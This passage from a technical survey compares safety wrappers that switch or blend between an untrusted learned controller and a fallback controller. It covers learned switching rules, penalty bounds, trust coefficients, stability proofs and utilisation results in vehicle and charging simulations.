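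A wrapper can recover some of the lost time without learning a rule. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three wrappers that simulate a fallback during operation. Model predictive shielding tests only whether the fallback could take over at the next update, while gatekeeper searches for the latest moment at which the fallback could take over safely. In the second example, gatekeeper would allow the excursion, because a handover two steps later, when the system is back at rest, is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the untrusted controller in command wherever model predictive shielding does. But gatekeeper also has to predict the untrusted controller's behaviour until the handover.

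### How the penalty makes the best rule safe

Miller and colleagues give the rule a reward for each step with the untrusted controller in command, discounted by a factor γ per step. The rule receives a penalty for entering a forbidden state, and the question is how large the penalty must be. For a plant with n states and a largest reward of r per step, they use

penalty = r / (γⁿ(1 - γ))

The rewards in a run add up to at most r/(1 - γ). If a rule depends only on the current state and the plant behaves predictably, a run that hasn't reached a forbidden state within n steps must have repeated a state, and will repeat the same loop forever. Any violation therefore happens within n steps, when at least γⁿ of the penalty remains after discounting. That is still enough to outweigh all the rewards, so an unsafe rule always has a negative total. A safe rule's total is at least zero, so if any safe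 rule exists, the best rule is safe.

With γ = 0.995, a reward of 1 and 10,000 states, the penalty is about 10²⁴. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of the longest training run, 400 steps in most scenarios, which lowers the penalty to about 1,500. The argument then rules out violations only within 400 steps. For a plant with random behaviour, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. If that path consists of 400 transitions with probability 0.1 each, the penalty has more than 400 digits, too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

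The proof covers only the exactly optimal rule. Miller and colleagues approximated it with a neural network trained by Proximal Policy Optimization, which isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. The method also doesn't keep the plant safe during learning. The simulated vehicles do break limits, which ends the run and incurs the penalty, so training has to take place in a simulator.

Training lasted 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps. Miller and colleagues tested the network after each round, and at the end they chose the best performer among those that had passed. In one scenario, they needed a network with twice as many units per layer to get a safe rule. The safety of the final rule therefore depends on these tests rather than on the theorem.

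### Utilisation in five scenarios

In every scenario, a vehicle follows a leader closely without hitting it. The main comparison is with a reachability-based rule, which calculates a set containing every state the vehicle could reach under the untrusted controller within some look-ahead time. The rule switches to the fallback if that set includes a forbidden state. The table gives average utilisation over 100 runs with random conditions.

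| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on a straight line | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle steering on a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft in three dimensions, with obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule led to a violation in these runs. But even 100 safe runs out of 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

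The learned rule used the untrusted controller more than the reachability-based rule did in three scenarios and less in two. Miller and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower use. The one that fits the figures better is that training produced a safe rule but not the best one. The other is that safety requirements almost entirely determined the rule in those two scenarios, leaving little to optimise. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the single follower and an obstacle, the reachability-based rule used the untrusted controller 25 percentage points more and still had no violations.

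They also tested a simulation-based rule, which predicts the vehicle's path but doesn't calculate a set guaranteed to contain every possible path. In cruise control it reached a utilisation of 66 to 70 per cent but broke the safety limit from two of the three starting conditions. For the vehicle steering on a plane, it had no violations and reached 65 to 69 per cent, while the learned rule reached 48 to 53 per cent. In three dimensions the learned rule reached 86 to 89 per cent and the simulation-based rule 66 per cent. The learned rule had no violations in any of these tests, although it had trained on only one of the starting conditions.

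The reachability-based rule allowed one violation of the limit in cruise control. This is surprising because the rule used the recoverable region there, which Miller and colleagues prove is safe if the plant starts inside it. A start outside the region or a mismatch with the simulated plant could explain the violation.

The learned rule was also much faster. In three dimensions, it took under 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 180 to 190 for the reachability-based rule and over 360 for the simulation-based one. A slower monitor has to be more cautious, leaving a wider margin because it decides later. In the *RTAEval* tests, the reachability-based rule averaged 59 milliseconds with three vehicles moving in two dimensions, longer than the 50-millisecond simulation step.

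Miller and colleagues then rewarded the rule for staying near the target position instead of for using the untrusted controller. In cruise control, utilisation fell from 65.3 to 5.6 per cent. The untrusted controller there always accelerates or brakes as hard as it can, so the fallback was evidently better at holding a position. Engineers who maximise utilisation assume that the untrusted controller performs better than the fallback.

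This approach mainly reduces the third source of caution, the conservative certificate, by replacing a calculated region with a rule learned from experience. It can also get around a weak fallback by relying on the untrusted controller to recover by itself, as in the second three-state example.

### Mixing two good controllers can make a bad one

Most wrappers that correct or replace commands are all-or-nothing, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out. Another option is to mix the two commands:

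u = λ × (untrusted command) + (1 - λ) × (fallback command)

The trust coefficient λ ranges from 0 (the fallback alone) to 1 (the untrusted controller alone). Jäger and colleagues consider such mixtures hard to verify because control shifts gradually between the two controllers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, show that a fixed λ can fail even if both controllers are stabilising. The earlier gains G and H, whose average is destabilising, are an example. A mixture with weight λ on H has the eigenvalues

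0.5 ± 2√(λ(1 - λ))

The larger one exceeds 1 for every λ between about 0.07 and 0.93, so almost any compromise between the two is unstable.

A very small λ doesn't solve the problem in general. Li and colleagues prove that for almost any fallback gain and any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, some stabilising gain makes the mixture unstable. They assume at least two state variables and as many independent commands as state variables.

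Suppose there are two state variables and the fallback's closed-loop matrix has a nonzero number b in its top right corner. An untrusted gain whose closed-loop matrix has 0.5 twice on the diagonal, zero in the top right corner and a number s in the bottom left is stabilising for any s, because both eigenvalues are 0.5. But the determinant of the mixture contains the term -λ(1 - λ)bs, whose magnitude grows without limit as s does. Since the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, at least one eigenvalue must have magnitude above 1 once s is large enough. If G is the fallback and λ is 0.01, s = 13 is enough.

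Their theorem is missing an exception. If the fallback multiplies every state variable by the same factor, each eigenvalue of the mixture is a weighted average of that factor and an eigenvalue of the other closed loop, so the mixture is always stable. The proof leaves this case out, but the theorem excludes it only when the factor is zero.

### Trust that only goes down

Li and colleagues therefore let λ fall during the run. Their plant is

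x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + f(x(t), u(t))

where A and B are known and f is an unknown nonlinear part that may change over time. The fallback is the optimal linear gain for A and B. The untrusted controller is a neural network trained beforehand.

The trust value λ starts at 1. At each step the algorithm calculates a suggested value λ' and sets λ to the smaller of λ' and the previous λ minus a fixed amount α, or to zero if that result is negative. To calculate λ', the algorithm compares the network's departures from the fallback with the linear model's errors so far. If those errors justify the departures, λ' is high.

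Trust stops falling only if the state reaches exactly zero. Otherwise the network loses all influence after at most about 1/α steps, and the fallback takes over permanently.

The stability proof uses this. Suppose the fallback alone satisfies the earlier bound with constants κ and ρ on the linear part of the plant, and f changes by at most L for each unit of change in its inputs. If

g = ρ + κL(1 + ‖K‖)

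is below 1, the fallback also stabilises the full plant, and the state shrinks by a factor of g per step in the long run. With a fallback gain of -0.7 on the one-variable plant, L must be below about 0.29. Li and colleagues prove that the size of the state is at most of order

(μ/g)^t₀ gᵗ |x(0)|

where t₀ is the step at which trust or the state reaches zero, and μ grows with the network's error. A poor network can therefore cause a large transient if trust falls slowly.

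Suppose the untrusted gain on the one-variable plant is -2.5 and λ' never lowers λ further. If trust falls by 0.1 a step, the state peaks at about 1.5 times its starting size. If it falls by 0.01 a step, the peak is about 11 times the starting size. A fast decline also removes a good network quickly, so α affects how much of that network's benefit is lost to caution, much as the threshold M does in Lu and Mo's wrapper.

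### The performance bound

Li and colleagues measure performance by the competitive ratio, which is the wrapper's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible for a controller that knew f in advance. Let ε limit the network's error, so that its command differs from the optimal one by at most ε times the size of the state. If ε and L are small enough, the competitive ratio is at most

(1 - λ)C + O(1/(1 - cε)) + O(L|x(0)|)

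where λ is the trust that remains at the end, and C and c depend on the plant and the cost. The first term comes from the fallback, the second from the network's error and the third from the unknown part of the plant.

In the formula, more trust in a good network improves the bound only if the final λ is above zero. That requires the state to reach exactly zero before λ does, which most plants won't do. For those plants, the first term applies in full.

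The bound is also loose. On the one-variable plant with f = 0 and equal weights on squared states and squared commands, the optimal gain is about -0.79 and C is about 43, although the fallback is already optimal and its true ratio is 1. The bound also requires ε to be below about 0.17, which limits the untrusted gain to between -0.96 and -0.62. Every gain in that range stabilises the plant by itself, so the performance guarantee here covers only controllers that don't need a wrapper, and the others have only the stability guarantee.

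### A 7 per cent loss and a 27 per cent gain

Li and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with four pre-trained controllers. They designed the fallback for a cart and pole with twice the true masses. Two of the pre-trained controllers became unstable when the pole started at a large angle, but the adaptive mixture still stabilised the pole. In these tests they limited how fast trust could fall, instead of using the fixed α, to avoid ending up with the fallback too soon.

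The second test simulated five electric-vehicle chargers using records from a real charging garage. The network had trained on data from May to August 2019. Working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic later changed when people charged their cars. The average total rewards were:

| Test period | Network alone | Adaptive mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | -7% |
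| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The first row shows directly how much performance is lost to caution, because the network was working in the conditions it had trained for. Li and colleagues describe the mixture as matching the network in that period, but it did 7 per cent worse. The later gains are larger, so the mixture is worthwhile if such shifts in conditions are common. The comparison doesn't include the fallback alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from mixing. The theory also doesn't strictly apply to this test, because it requires f to be zero when the state and command are zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that newly arriving cars break that condition.

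The mixture mainly reduces the performance lost to a weak fallback, because the network keeps contributing as long as it is trusted. It also evaluates the network partly from observed model errors instead of assuming the worst case. Engineers still have to assume a worst-case limit on f.

### Comparisons on the same plant

Several 2026 studies compare wrappers on the same plant, but within one family of methods. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put different certificates into filters around the same controller and measured safety and task progress. One of their two test plants is a car with five state variables on a race track. They conclude that numerical reachability analysis comes closest to the largest possible safe region for plants with few state variables and known equations. Barrier functions need far less computation, but actuator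 limits make them harder to design. Wang, Cohen and colleagues prefer learned certificates for plants with many state variables because these certificates need less manual tuning.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures false rejections. Its filters evaluate actions using a compressed representation of camera images, and all were tested with the same starts, goals and obstacle positions. With two of the representations, the filter rejected many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most goals. With a representation trained separately for safety, the filter prevented most contacts and the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The planner also reached as many goals with a filter that was given the obstacle's exact position. The lost goals therefore resulted from poor information, a form of the second source of caution.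 However, more runs ended in contact with a wall when the filter used the safety-trained representation.

For filters that correct commands, engineers can measure the size of the corrections. Making the smallest correction now may require a larger one later, so *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, its filter used about half the average correction effort of a conventional barrier-function filter. The filter keeps the original safety constraints, so a poor estimate can waste effort but, under the method's assumptions, can't make the filter unsafe.

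No published comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a gain check, a command threshold, a trust coefficient and a Simplex monitor on the same plant. The one-variable plant without an actuator limit gives some idea of how much they could differ. Suppose the untrusted gain is the good one, -1.2, the fallback gain is -0.7, and the noise has variance 1. A gain check based on V = x² accepts the untrusted gain and loses nothing. Lu and Mo's threshold loses about 8 per cent with M = 1. Li and colleagues' trust coefficient loses 33 per cent in the long run, because noise keeps the state from settling at zero and trust runs out. The CALF-Wrapper also loses 33 per cent, because it lets the policy act only finitely many times.

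These wrappers need different information and serve different purposes. Li and colleagues designed their method for a nonlinear plant without persistent noise, and the CALF-Wrapper is meant to reach a goal rather than hold a plant steady against disturbances. A fair test should include tasks of each kind.
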